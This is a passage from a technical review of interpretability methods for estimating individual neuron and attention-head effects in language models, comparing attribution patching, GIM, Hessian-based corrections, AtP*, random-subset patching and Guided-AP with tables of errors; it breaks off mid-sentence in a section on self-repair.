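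GIM had the highest average score on a public benchmark of circuit faithfulness, at 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for the plain estimate. On the benchmark's second measure, which ignores the signs of the scores, GIM and EAP-IG were about level. Edin and colleagues suggest GIM may be better at telling positive effects from negative ones. That would help little in finding missed neurons, because the ranking used for checking ignores signs.

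### The test on single components

Zhang and Wang tested whether GIM estimates the effects of individual attention heads. For each task, they took the five heads with the largest true effects and measured the average error of their estimates as a percentage of the range of true effects. GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. Some of the results were:

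| Model and task | Error of the plain estimate | Error of GIM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 77.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 21.2% |
| GPT-2, later year | 44.1% | 41.4% |

GIM had the lower error only in the last row, and even there its ranking recovered fewer of the most important heads.

Zhang and Wang do not think this refutes GIM, because its purpose is to find edges that together form a faithful circuit, and a method can do this well while misjudging individual components. Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate the combined effect of changing several interacting components, so its scores should differ from single-component effects where those interactions are strong.

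Part of the error may also be harmless. If a method halved every correct estimate, it would do badly on this measure but still rank the heads perfectly. But GIM reduces some estimates more than others, because some routes pass through more multiplications, so it can also change the ranking. The drop in head recovery on GPT-2 suggests that these changes sometimes matter.

Zhang and Wang left RelP out of the comparison because it had been tested on components of a different size. Its correlations are high for whole layers but have not been measured for single neurons. A researcher could measure them by patching every neuron in a few layers, as Zhang and colleagues did in Gemma-2-9B, and check whether RelP raises the neurons that the plain estimate ranks too low. Until then, it is safer to use RelP as a second ranking than as a replacement. This takes only one more backward pass, and a neuron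 near the top of either list would still get checked.

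## The view that the missing term is curvature downstream

RelP and GIM change the backward pass by fixed rules, whatever the size of the patch. Zhang and Wang keep the ordinary gradient and add the next term of the Taylor expansion, which depends on the metric's second derivative, or curvature. They argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from curvature in the layers after the patched component, and that earlier corrections fell short because they addressed only the nonlinear function next to that component.

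Optimal Brain Damage, an earlier paper on pruning, used only the second-order term. A patching metric usually has a nonzero gradient, so Zhang and Wang keep both the first-order and second-order terms. With the KL divergence, the first-order estimate is zero for every neuron, so the second-order term is the first that can differ between neurons.

### Adding the second-order term

For a single neuron, the corrected estimate is

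$$\hat{\Delta}_{\text{HVP}} = M'(a)\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,\delta^2.$$

An attention head's output is a vector, so the second derivatives with respect to it form a matrix $H$, the Hessian, and the correction becomes $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$. Zhang and Wang compute this without building the matrix. They run the usual backward pass to get the gradient, but keep a record of the calculation so that they can differentiate it again. They then take the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$, and a second backward pass from that number gives $H\delta$, the Hessian-vector product (HVP). The correction is half the dot product of $\delta$ and $H\delta$.

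In the logistic example, where the activation falls from 6 to 0, the second derivative at 6 is about −0.00245. The correction is therefore −0.044, which changes the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059. The corrected estimate is four times the plain one but only 12% of the true effect of −0.498. The curve is so flat at 6 that even its second derivative there barely reflects the steep part near 0.

A single correction can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the activation on the same curve falls from 2 to −4. The plain estimate is −0.63, reasonably close to the true effect of −0.863. The slope gets steeper as the activation starts to fall from 2, and the correction extrapolates that rate of steepening all the way to −4. The corrected estimate is −2.07, although the metric can't change by more than 1.

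The remedy is to split the patch into $K$ equal steps and recompute both derivatives at the start of each:

$$\hat{\Delta}_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[M'(a_k)\,\frac{\delta}{K} + \tfrac{1}{2}M''(a_k)\left(\frac{\delta}{K}\right)^2\right], \qquad a_k = a + \frac{k}{K}\,\delta.$$

A few steps are enough in both examples:

| Estimate | Activation moves from 6 to 0 | Activation moves from 2 to −4 |
|---|---|---|
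| Gradient only | −0.015 | −0.630 |
| One step | −0.059 | −2.069 |
| Two steps | −0.338 | −0.856 |
| Five steps | −0.488 | −0.884 |
| True effect | −0.498 | −0.863 |

The error of a single step is at most proportional to the cube of its length. Splitting the patch gives $K$ errors, each with a limit $1/K^3$ as large, so the total error is at most

$$\frac{L\,|\delta|^3}{6K^2},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the second derivative changes along the way. For the logistic curve, $L = 0.125$ is large enough. With a change of 6, the bound is then 4.5 for one step, which is useless for a metric between 0 and 1, and 0.18 for five steps. The actual errors in the first example are 0.44 and 0.009.

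Nobody knows $L$ in advance for a real model, so Zhang and Wang estimated it for attention heads by computing second derivatives at three points along each path. The resulting bound held in 82% of cases in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, so it is useful but not guaranteed to hold. In GPT-2, the typical estimate of $L$ fell steadily from the first layer to the last. This fits Nanda's expectation that a linear estimate works best near the end of a circuit, although Gemma showed no such trend.

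A single step can estimate the effect poorly when a later neuron is off on the clean prompt. In the earlier example, a patch moves a later GELU neuron's pre-activation from −4 to 2 and raises its output by 1.95. The one-step estimate is −0.037, which has the wrong sign because GELU dips slightly below zero before it rises. With five steps, the estimate is 1.98.

### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang ran their main comparison on attention heads. The errors below use the same measure as their test of GIM, which covers the five heads with the largest true effects:

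| Task | Model | Gradient only | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Names | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Names | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Names | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Names | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Later year | GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Later year | Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% |
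| Later year | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Facts | Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| Facts | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Facts | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Facts | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

One step reduced the error everywhere except on names in Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. Zhang and Wang explain that the patches there were too large for a single Taylor step, as in the move from 2 to −4 above. Five steps brought the error below that of the plain estimate.

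The results on facts fit the theory less well. Going from one step to five lowered the error by less than 4 percentage points in every model and left an error of at least 32%. In the three smaller models, integrated gradients along each head's own path gave an error within about half a point of that five-step result. Both methods should approach the true effect as the steps get smaller. When their estimates are similar but still differ from the true effect, the remaining error may have a source other than smooth curvature, or the metric may bend too sharply along the path for this many steps to capture.

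Zhang and Wang don't explain the gap. The same pattern appears for names in Pythia-410M, where taking the median of each head's estimates from 5, 10 and 20 steps lowered the error only to 17.6%.

Better estimates also helped identify the most important heads. On the later-year task in GPT-2, the plain estimate found 70.1% of the true top five, one step found 72.5%, and five steps found 83.2%.

The clearest example of a recovered miss is L4H11, a GPT-2 head that detects repeated tokens. On the names task, its effects were:

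| Measure | Size of effect | Rank among 144 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.765 | 7 |
| Gradient only | 0.174 | 27 |
| One-step correction | 0.404 | 12 |

A researcher checking the top 20 heads would have missed L4H11 with the plain estimate but found it with the corrected one, even though the correction supplied only 39% of the missing effect. The ranking of all the heads hardly changed, and its correlation with the true ranking went from 0.568 to 0.567.

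For names in Pythia-410M, the single step ranked some of the most important heads outside the top five. Every ranking test in the paper used heads, so none tested whether the correction recovers missed neurons.

### Pre-activation and post-activation neurons

For neurons, Zhang and Wang report the median relative error of the estimates. The benefit of one correction step depended heavily on whether they used pre-activations or post-activations:

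| Model | Neuron value | Gradient only | One step | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pre-activation | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63% |
| Pythia-410M | Pre-activation | 35.2% | 11.7% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | Post-activation | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Pre-activation | 35.4% | 15.6% | 56% |
| Pythia-2.8B | Post-activation | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2% |

Switching from pre-activations to post-activations lowers the median error by more than 80% in both Pythia models. This is a larger improvement than the Hessian correction makes, and it requires no second derivatives. The comparison is rough for Pythia-410M because the two samples differ in size, but the pattern is the same in the larger model. Zhang and Wang advise that plain attribution patching is sufficient for post-activation neurons.

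These figures also bear on where the error comes from. Let $z$ be a neuron's pre-activation, $f$ its nonlinear function, and $G$ the metric as a function of its post-activation, so that $M(z) = G(f(z))$. Differentiating twice gives

$$M''(z) = G'(f(z))\,f''(z) + G''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2.$$

The first term comes from the neuron's own nonlinear function and the second from the rest of the network. An estimate built on the post-activation avoids the first term. Its error of 4% to 6% therefore roughly measures the downstream part, compared with a total error of about 35%. For neurons, most of the error that Zhang and Wang correct is local, which is the opposite of their general claim.

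For attention heads, the missing term is curvature downstream almost by definition. Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which comes after the softmax, so the only nonlinearities the change passes through are downstream of the head. The correction reduced the median error on heads by 72% to 90% across four models.

But the correction hardly helped post-activation neurons, even though they began with a similar median error. If smooth downstream curvature caused that error too, the correction should have removed much of it. Rounding is one possible explanation, because a single neuron's effect can be tiny. Zhang and colleagues found that, in their study of neurons in Gemma-2-9B, calculating the model's final output at higher precision cut the measured benefit of their method on names from 17.4% to 10.1%.

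A low median error doesn't rule out a few large misses. A neuron that feeds a saturated attention head could still have a badly wrong estimate, and a second-order term might help there. Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing large neurons when they applied the one-step correction to the 256 neurons with the largest estimates in each Gemma layer. The total error, as a share of the layer's total effect, was:

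| Task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Exact checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 1.474% | 1.321% | 1.292% |
| Facts | 1.828% | 1.758% | 1.725% |
| Verb agreement | 1.404% | 1.029% | 0.909% |

The correction achieved 68% to 84% of the reduction that exact checks did, so it was fairly accurate for these neurons. But exact checks took far less time. The correction also never reached a neuron whose estimate was too small, because the neurons were chosen by their plain estimates.

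### Whether earlier fixes are merely local

To support their claim about earlier methods, Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative, $M''(z)$, with the second derivative of the neuron's own function, $f''(z)$, for pre-activation neurons. $M''(z)$ was 2 to 66 times as large as $f''(z)$ across three model families, and the correlation between them was only 0.04. When they used $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$ to correct the estimates, the error exceeded 750%.

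This comparison leaves out the factor $G'$. By the chain rule above, the local contribution to the metric's curvature is $G'f''$. Suppose two neurons have the same pre-activation, and the metric is a linear function of each post-activation, with a slope of 3 for the first neuron and −0.05 for the second. All the curvature is then local, but the full second derivative is $3f''$ for the first neuron and $-0.05f''$ for the second.

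Differences in $G'$ could therefore produce a wide range of ratios and a correlation near zero without any downstream curvature. The true gap may still be large, since a single neuron's gradient is probably well below 1 in most cases, but this measurement can't show how much of the gap is downstream.

Zhang and Wang's figure of the gap labels AtP\* and GIM as methods that use only the local quantity, which is inaccurate for AtP\*. Its query-key fix uses the exact change in the attention weights, not $f''$, and includes the metric's gradient, the factor missing above. The fix is local only in the narrower sense that it stops at the softmax. But Kramár and colleagues found that most of the misses among queries and keys occur at the softmax, and Zhang and Wang did not test queries or keys.

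The description fits GradDrop even less well. As Kramár and colleagues point out, removing a layer's gradient is equivalent to holding that layer's output at its clean value while the neuron changes, so the estimate reflects routes through the whole network. GradDrop leaves out the curvature along those routes.

Zhang and Wang also compared the methods directly on 20 prompts in Pythia-410M:

| Method | Error on attention heads | Error on pre-activation neurons |
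|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP\*, as reimplemented | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| One-step Hessian correction | 1.0% | 11.7% |

They had no official code for AtP\* and wrote their own version from the published description. Their account of it differs from the original in two ways. They describe the query-key part as making the softmax linear, but the original recomputes the softmax exactly. They also say that GradDrop suppresses gradients from components whose activation moves to a different region of its nonlinear function, but the original drops every layer in turn, regardless of the activations. Their table lists AtP\* as needing the same computation as plain attribution patching, which would not be true of the original GradDrop. These results are therefore weak evidence about AtP\* as Kramár and colleagues designed it.

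Average error is also the wrong test for GradDrop, which deliberately inflates some estimates to stop large components from ranking too low. A fairer test would apply the Hessian correction to the three neurons that GradDrop recovered in Pythia-12B. The correction could in principle help with cancellation as well as saturation. In the earlier example, a neuron has a true effect of 0.2 but an estimate of 0.01, because the gradient overstates its indirect effect by 0.19. If that error is mostly second-order, one Hessian-vector product would remove most of it without treating the direct and indirect effects separately.

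### The reliability score

Zhang and Wang use the second-order term as a warning as well as a correction. Their reliability score divides the size of the correction by the size of the plain estimate, so a higher score means a less reliable estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\left|\tfrac{1}{2}M''(a)\,\delta^2\right|}{\left|M'(a)\,\delta\right|}.$$

If the rest of the error is at most $\alpha$ times the second-order term, with $\alpha$ below 1, then

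$$(1-\alpha)\,\tilde{R} \;\le\; \frac{|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}|}{|\hat{\Delta}|} \;\le\; (1+\alpha)\,\tilde{R}.$$

For small patches, $\alpha$ is usually small and the score is close to the relative error. L4H11 had a score of 1.32, above the threshold of 0.3 that Zhang and Wang recommend for flagging an estimate.

The bound is less useful for large patches. When the activation fed into a logistic function falls from 6 to 0, the score is about 3, which correctly flags the estimate as unreliable, but the actual error is 33 times the estimate. When the activation rises from 0 to 6, the score is zero because the second derivative at the start is zero, yet the estimate is three times too large. This overestimate matters less in a search for missed neurons, because an overestimated neuron gets checked anyway.

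Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all the estimates, and only 36% of those were that far off. The score rated 0.70 at separating good estimates from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, this rose above 0.97 in every model they tested.

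A score that divides by the estimate is undefined when the estimate is zero. Zhang and Wang treat the score as infinite in that case, so they always flag the component. But flagging doesn't ensure a useful correction. If a neuron affects the output only through a later ReLU neuron that is off on the clean prompt, both derivatives are zero and the one-step estimate stays at zero.

Estimates close to zero are a bigger practical problem. A neuron with an estimate of 0.00001 and a correction of the same size has a score of 1. Another with an estimate of 0.5 and a correction of 0.1 has a score of only 0.2, although its correction is 10,000 times as large. Searching millions of neurons by score alone would find many that barely matter. Ranking neurons by the size of the corrected estimate avoids this.

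### How the claimed saving is counted

In the proposed workflow, a researcher estimates every component's effect with attribution patching, flags the estimates with high scores, and corrects only those. On the names task in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang report that a threshold of 0.1 gave 97% of the benefit of correcting every head, with 28% of the computation.

But the score's numerator is the correction itself, so a researcher must compute a Hessian-vector product for every head before deciding which heads to flag. After that, correcting an estimate takes one addition, so there is no reason to leave any uncorrected. The 28% figure makes sense only if the scores require no computation.

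Zhang and Wang's timings for GPT-2's 32,491 edges leave out the same step. Plain estimates took 1.6 seconds and the full correction 5.8. They estimate 1.9 seconds for the selective version, which flags 7% of the edges. This matches 1.6 seconds plus 7% of the 4.2 seconds that the full correction adds, so the estimate seems to include Hessian-vector products only for the flagged edges.

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step version and ten for the five-step version. Scoring every head with one step and then running all five on the worst 28% would take an average of $2 + 0.28 \times 10 = 4.8$ passes per head, about half as many as running five steps on every head.

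The 97% also depends on the threshold, the model and the measure of error. At the recommended threshold of 0.3, the selective method reduced the median error by 10% in Pythia-410M, 24% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30% in Gemma-2-2B, while correcting every head reduced it by 72% to 90%. The median is a harsh test for a method that flags fewer than a fifth of the components, but these reductions are far below 97%.

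Zhang and Wang suggest that one Hessian-vector product can serve all components at once, with each component's correction read from its own part of the result. This would make the scores nearly free, but it changes what they measure. If every component moves together, the part belonging to component $i$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i\sum_j H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Estimating the effect of activation patching on component $i$ alone requires only the term with $j = i$. The other terms describe how $i$ interacts with every other component. In the earlier example, the metric is A × B and both neurons fall from 1 to 0. The plain estimate for A is −1, which is exactly right. The shared product adds 0.5, giving −0.5, the same wrong answer as joint-path integrated gradients.

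These interactions can be much larger than a component's own curvature. Zhang and colleagues measured their combined size for attention heads on the names task in Qwen3-8B. It was typically 5.8 times a head's own curvature with 32 heads, and 77 times with all 1,152.

Randomly flipping the signs of the changes and averaging many products would cancel the interactions in the long run. But the noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of products, so reducing it to the size of a typical head's own curvature would take about $77^2$, or nearly 6,000, products. Computing a separate product for each head would take only 1,152. For a single neuron, even one separate product takes more computation than measuring the neuron's effect exactly with a forward pass.

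## The view that some neurons should be measured exactly

Because measuring a single neuron's effect exactly is quicker than refining its estimate, some researchers keep the plain first-order estimate and use any extra computation for interventions. Patching every neuron separately would take too much computation, so they need each run to provide information about many neurons. One approach patches a random set of neurons together and works out how much each contributed. Another patches a few neurons separately and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the others.

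### Patching random subsets

As mentioned earlier, Kramár and colleagues look for missed components by patching random subsets. In each run, they include every neuron independently with a small probability $p$, replace all the included activations at once, and record the change in the metric. They used a $p$ of 1% or 3%, because larger values consistently did worse. After $m$ runs, the estimated effect of neuron $i$ is the average change over the runs that included it, minus the average over the runs that left it out:

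$$\hat{\Delta}_i^{\text{sub}} = \bar{I}_i^{+} - \bar{I}_i^{-}.$$

The method assumes that separate effects add up. Any other neuron appears about equally often in both groups of runs, so under this assumption its contribution cancels out in the difference between them. Since the method uses no gradient, it won't miss a neuron because a function is saturated or because of a small error in a nearly cancelling indirect effect.

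What can hide a neuron is noise from the others. In any one run, neuron $j$ contributes a variance of $p(1-p)\Delta_j^2$. If effects are additive, the standard error of the estimate works out as roughly

$$\text{SE}_i \approx \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq i}\Delta_j^2}.$$

Suppose a million neurons have effects of 0.0001 in either direction, and one missed neuron has an effect of 0.1. After 1,000 runs, the standard error for the missed neuron is about 0.003, so it stands out. Patching the neurons one at a time would take a million runs. But if the pool also contains one neuron with an effect of 1, the standard error rises to about 0.03, and thousands of unimportant neurons will seem to have effects of 0.1 by chance. This is a good reason to use the gradient first, because the neurons with the largest estimates usually include those that would add the most noise. Setting them aside makes the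 rest much easier to search.

Real effects are not exactly additive. Let $\sigma_{ij}$ be the extra change in the metric when neurons $i$ and $j$ are patched together. Kramár and colleagues show that the expected estimate is then

$$\Delta_i + p\sum_{j \neq i}\sigma_{ij}.$$

A single strong interaction adds little bias. In the earlier example, where either of two neurons is enough, each has a true effect of 0, but patching both changes the metric by −1. With $p$ at 1%, each gets an estimate of −0.01. Many weak interactions can add up to a larger bias. If a missed neuron has an effect of 0.1, and each of 10,000 others reduces that effect by 1% when patched alongside it, the interactions sum to −10. The bias is then −0.1, which cancels the neuron's effect and leaves an estimate of 0. A researcher could test for this by repeating the sampling with a smaller $p$, because the bias shrinks in proportion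 to $p$.

When the goal is an average over many prompt pairs, each run can use a different pair, so the same number of runs covers the whole set. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) uses a closely related method, COAR, on models ranging from random forests to deep neural networks. COAR ablates random subsets of a fixed size and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were ablated. Regression can adjust for the effects of the other components in each subset, which add noise to a simple difference of averages. But ordinary regression has no unique solution when there are fewer runs than components, which is a serious limitation with millions of neurons.

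### An upper limit on the largest missed neuron

Kramár and colleagues turn these averages into a limit on what the gradient could have missed. For each neuron outside the top group, they suppose that its effect is at least some threshold $\theta$ and calculate how unlikely the observed difference would then be. They use Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances. The limit is the smallest $\theta$ that the test rules out for every neuron, which is equivalent to

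$$\theta = \max_i\left(\left|\hat{\Delta}_i^{\text{sub}}\right| + t_i\,\text{SE}_i\right).$$

The multiplier $t_i$ depends on the confidence level and is about 2.3 for 99% confidence with many samples.

The million tests don't need the usual correction for misleading results that occur by chance, because every neuron must pass before a researcher claims that no large neuron remains. If one neuron does have an effect above $\theta$, the researcher makes this false claim only when that neuron passes by mistake, and the confidence level already limits how often this happens.

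In the example above, the limit after 1,000 runs would be about 0.11, and more runs could lower it only to 0.1, the size of the missed neuron. Without that neuron, the largest chance result among the million others would be about 0.015, and the limit would be roughly 0.02. A hundred times as many runs would lower the limit to 0.002.

The limit behaved in both ways in the examples from Kramár and colleagues described earlier. One example was a single prompt pair with a large miss, and the other was a set of prompt pairs with no large miss.

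A limit that stops falling is therefore a warning, and the obvious component to patch next is the one that sets the maximum. While the limit is still falling, it shows only that no remaining component has an effect above the current limit. A limit of 0.02 is reassuring if the known neurons have effects of around 0.5, but not if they have effects of 0.03.

The guarantee also depends on the test's assumptions. Kramár and colleagues found that their samples were mostly close to a normal distribution, though they suggest that a bootstrap, which resamples the data, may be more reliable. Neither test would correct the bias from interactions. In the example with 10,000 weak interactions, the limit could fall well below 0.1 even though a neuron with an effect of 0.1 remained.

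### Searching in blocks

A simpler search assigns neurons at random to fixed blocks, patches each block as a whole, and then tests each neuron in the blocks with the largest effects. With a million neurons in blocks of 250, the first stage takes 4,000 runs, and each block selected for the second stage takes another 250. Using smaller blocks reduces the number of runs per selected block but increases the number in the first stage. With small or large blocks, two neurons with large, opposite effects can offset each other if they fall in the same block.

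Hierarchical search groups the blocks into larger blocks and repeatedly divides the most promising one into three. If only one of a million neurons had any effect, this would find it in about 40 runs. But in a real model, the largest blocks contain so many small effects that a block's total effect reveals little about any one neuron.

Both searches must be rerun for each prompt pair. Kramár and colleagues suggest using blocks for a single pair and random subsets for many pairs, mainly when the components are whole layers and the gradient is less reliable. For single neurons, the gradient did better than all of these methods in the Pythia sweep.

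### How Guided-AP corrects the unmeasured neurons

Zhang and colleagues combine the gradient with exact measurements in a method called Guided-AP. They observed that on a single prompt, the errors of many components have the same sign. A small sample can then reveal roughly how far off the other estimates are. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons, the procedure is:

1. Compute the plain estimate for every neuron and sort the neurons by its absolute size.
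2. Divide the sorted list into eight equal groups and pick eight neurons at random from each. Patch these 64 neurons, called the pilot.
3. Subtract each pilot neuron's estimate from its true effect to get its error, and find the median of the 64 errors.
4. Patch the 192 neurons outside the pilot that have the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact effects for all 256 measured neurons, and add the median error to the estimates of the other 14,080.

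Compared with the earlier baseline, which only checks the largest estimates, Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error for the same running time by:

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 17.4% | 24.0% | 17.3% |
| Facts | 26.2% | 12.3% | 17.5% |
| Verb agreement | 19.9% | 10.9% | 13.7% |

The Gemma results cover 100 prompts per task, but the sample for Qwen3-32B is much smaller, with only 10 prompts for names.

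The pilot has to represent ordinary neurons. Zhang and colleagues also tried using the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates, which would make the pilot's measurements unnecessary. On Gemma, this nearly doubled the error on names and verb agreement, because the largest estimates tend to be wrong in a different way from the rest. Dividing the list into groups mattered less, since a pilot drawn at random from the whole layer did about as well.

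The median also matters, because a few large errors can distort a mean. On the names task, the mean of the same 64 errors gave an improvement of only 5.0%, compared with 17.3% for the median. Zhang and colleagues express the total gain over the baseline as

$$\text{gain} = H - E - C,$$

where $H$ is what the best possible common shift would achieve, $E$ is the loss from estimating that shift with a small pilot, and $C$ is the loss from checking fewer of the largest estimates. For facts in Gemma, $H$ was about 27 percentage points and the two losses together came to only about 1 point.

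Some of the shared error may come from rounding. Activation patching subtracts the same clean-run metric from every patched-run metric, so a rounding error in the clean-run metric would shift all the measured effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a more precise final output but kept the old estimates, the gain on verb agreement in Qwen3-14B fell from 10.9% to 4.1%. It rose back to 9.5% when the exact measurements also used the more precise output. Rounding in that last step therefore can't explain the whole gain, although the rest of the model still ran at ordinary precision.

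### Why a common shift rarely recovers a missed neuron

Guided-AP can lower the average error considerably without finding any missed neurons. Take the saturated neuron from the logistic example, with a true effect of −0.498 and an estimate of −0.015, and four unmeasured neurons with small errors. The median error of the five is −0.003:

| Neuron | True effect | Estimate | Estimate after the shift |
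|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.043 | −0.040 | −0.043 |
| B | −0.032 | −0.030 | −0.033 |
| C | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.022 |
| D | 0.017 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| Saturated | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.018 |

The total error on the four ordinary neurons falls from 0.012 to 0.002, but the saturated neuron's estimate is still far too small. That neuron moves up one place, past D, because the shift enlarges negative estimates and shrinks positive ones. Two neurons whose estimates have the same sign keep their order unless the shift changes the sign of one of them. Two neurons whose estimates have opposite signs can swap only if the estimates differ in size by less than twice the shift.

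Even this slight reordering doesn't affect which neurons Guided-AP checks, because step 4 follows the original ranking. The pilot also leaves fewer measurements for the top of that ranking. A baseline with 256 measurements would usually check the neuron with the 230th-largest estimate, but Guided-AP would probably skip it.

The pilot could include a missed neuron by luck. Each neuron has about a 1 in 224 chance of being in the pilot for a given prompt, so if the same neuron is missed on 100 prompts, separate pilots have a 36% chance of including it at least once. But finding no large misses among a pilot's 64 neurons is weak evidence that there are none, because as many as 4.6% of the layer's neurons, or more than 600, could still be missed at 95% confidence. Random-subset patching is better suited to checking for missed neurons because every run tests all the remaining neurons.

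In the neuron experiments, Guided-AP was no better than the baseline at finding the largest effects, but little improvement was possible because both had nearly perfect recall of the top ten. The gain in accuracy is more useful to someone who needs accurate effect estimates for a whole layer than to someone searching for a few important neurons.

### Learning errors from earlier prompts

A second version of Guided-AP has a better chance in principle, because it learns each component's own error. If a component's effect is underestimated on every prompt for the same reason, a few measurements could be enough to correct the estimate on later prompts.

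Zhang and colleagues tested this version on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For each task, they made 1,600 exact measurements over 50 prompts, found the average error of each measured head, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On facts, this lowered the error in the average effects by 75% in Qwen3 and 79% in Qwen2.5. On names in Qwen2.5, it raised the error by 52%. On verb agreement, the improvements were too uncertain to show a benefit.

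Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm to how they chose the measurements. On each prompt, they measured the heads with the largest estimates, so a head's measured errors came only from prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head has an error of −0.3 on 10 of 100 prompts and no error on the rest, so its average error is −0.03. If all the measurements come from those 10 prompts, the correction is −0.3, and the error in the average grows from 0.03 to 0.27. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice its size.

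The same choice of measurements limits how many missed components the method can recover. The 1,600 measurements covered only 10% to 28% of the heads, depending on the model and task. A head whose estimate was small on every prompt was never measured, so its average estimate was not corrected. Measuring some components at random, as the single-prompt version does, would give these heads a chance of being measured.

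Zhang and colleagues also used the measured errors to decide which heads to check on new prompts. This requires knowing the typical size of a head's error rather than its average, because positive and negative errors cancel. If a head's error alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 from prompt to prompt, its average is zero and no fixed correction would help, but checking the head on each prompt would. Zhang and Wang, who also worked on Guided-AP, describe it as complementary to their Hessian correction, which chooses components by their curvature relative to their estimates.

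The learned choice of checks had mixed results. With 16 checks per prompt, and with total computation held equal over a projected 10,000 prompts, it lowered the error on names by 12% in Qwen3 but raised it by 29% in Qwen2.5. On facts, it raised the error by about a fifth in both models. The largest estimates on facts already included most of the largest errors, so the simpler ranking by estimate size was hard to improve on.

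### Random curvature probes

Zhang and colleagues tried a second source of information about errors, curvature, which they estimated for every head instead of only those with large estimated effects. They did this using Hessian-vector products that all the heads share.

Let $G$ be the matrix of second derivatives when each component moves from its clean activation towards its contrasting one. A probe assigns every component a random sign, $s_i = \pm 1$, computes $Gs$ with one Hessian-vector product, and multiplies each entry by that component's sign:

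$$s_i\sum_{k} G_{ik}\,s_k = G_{ii} + \sum_{k \neq i} s_i s_k\,G_{ik}.$$

The first term is the component's own curvature, half of which is the second-order correction to its estimate. The other terms are the interactions described earlier, which average out slowly. Zhang and colleagues used eight probes on each of 50 prompts.

Correcting the average effects with these probes lowered the error on facts by about 46% in both models, less than exact measurements did. On names, the probes lowered the error by 33% in Qwen3 and 8% in Qwen2.5, whereas exact measurements had raised it in both. The probes also did better at choosing which heads to check when the budget was large. With 128 checks per prompt, they lowered the error by 12% to 35% in all six combinations of model and task, but with 16 checks they raised it in three.

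Lower error did not reliably mean better recall of the largest effects. The probes can reach heads with small estimates, but they detect only curvature at the clean activation. For the saturated neuron above, half the second derivative times the squared change is about −0.044, while the error is −0.483, so a probe would greatly understate the importance of a component like this. Neurons would probably also require more probes, because interaction noise grew with the number of heads and a single MLP layer has many more neurons than these models have heads.

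## What counts as a neuron's true effect

A correction can only be judged against a measured effect. Most tests so far have measured this effect by patching one activation from a contrasting prompt into the clean prompt. Researchers also measure it by calculating a neuron's direct contribution to the output, setting the neuron to zero, or putting its clean value into the contrasting prompt. These measurements can disagree widely even when each is exact, so a neuron that counts as missed under one definition may be correctly ranked near the bottom under another.

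### Direct and total effects

The direct effect is what a neuron adds to the correct token's logit through the residual stream alone. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) computes it for whole layers by converting a layer's output directly into logits, with the final normalisation's denominator held at its usual value. The total effect, which activation patching measures, also includes everything later layers do in response.

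Under these conditions the direct effect on a logit is linear in the activation, so a gradient that follows only the direct path gives it exactly. A researcher who wanted only direct effects would therefore miss no neurons. But the direct effect leaves out neurons that work through other components, such as every neuron at the city's own position in the Barcelona prompt.

Whether a correction improves an estimate can depend on which effect is the target. For the earlier neuron whose total effect was 0.01, GradDrop's estimate of 0.10 was ten times too high. But if the target is that neuron's direct effect of 1.0, both estimates are far too low, and GradDrop's is slightly closer than the plain estimate of 0.01.

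### How later layers compensate

McGrath and colleagues expected total effects to be at least as large as direct ones, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. They tested this on factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, replacing each layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger. In one example, when they replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and made up for part of the loss. They called this compensation the hydra effect. Some later MLPs, which normally push the leading token's logit down, also pushed it down less.

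Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behaviour for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as

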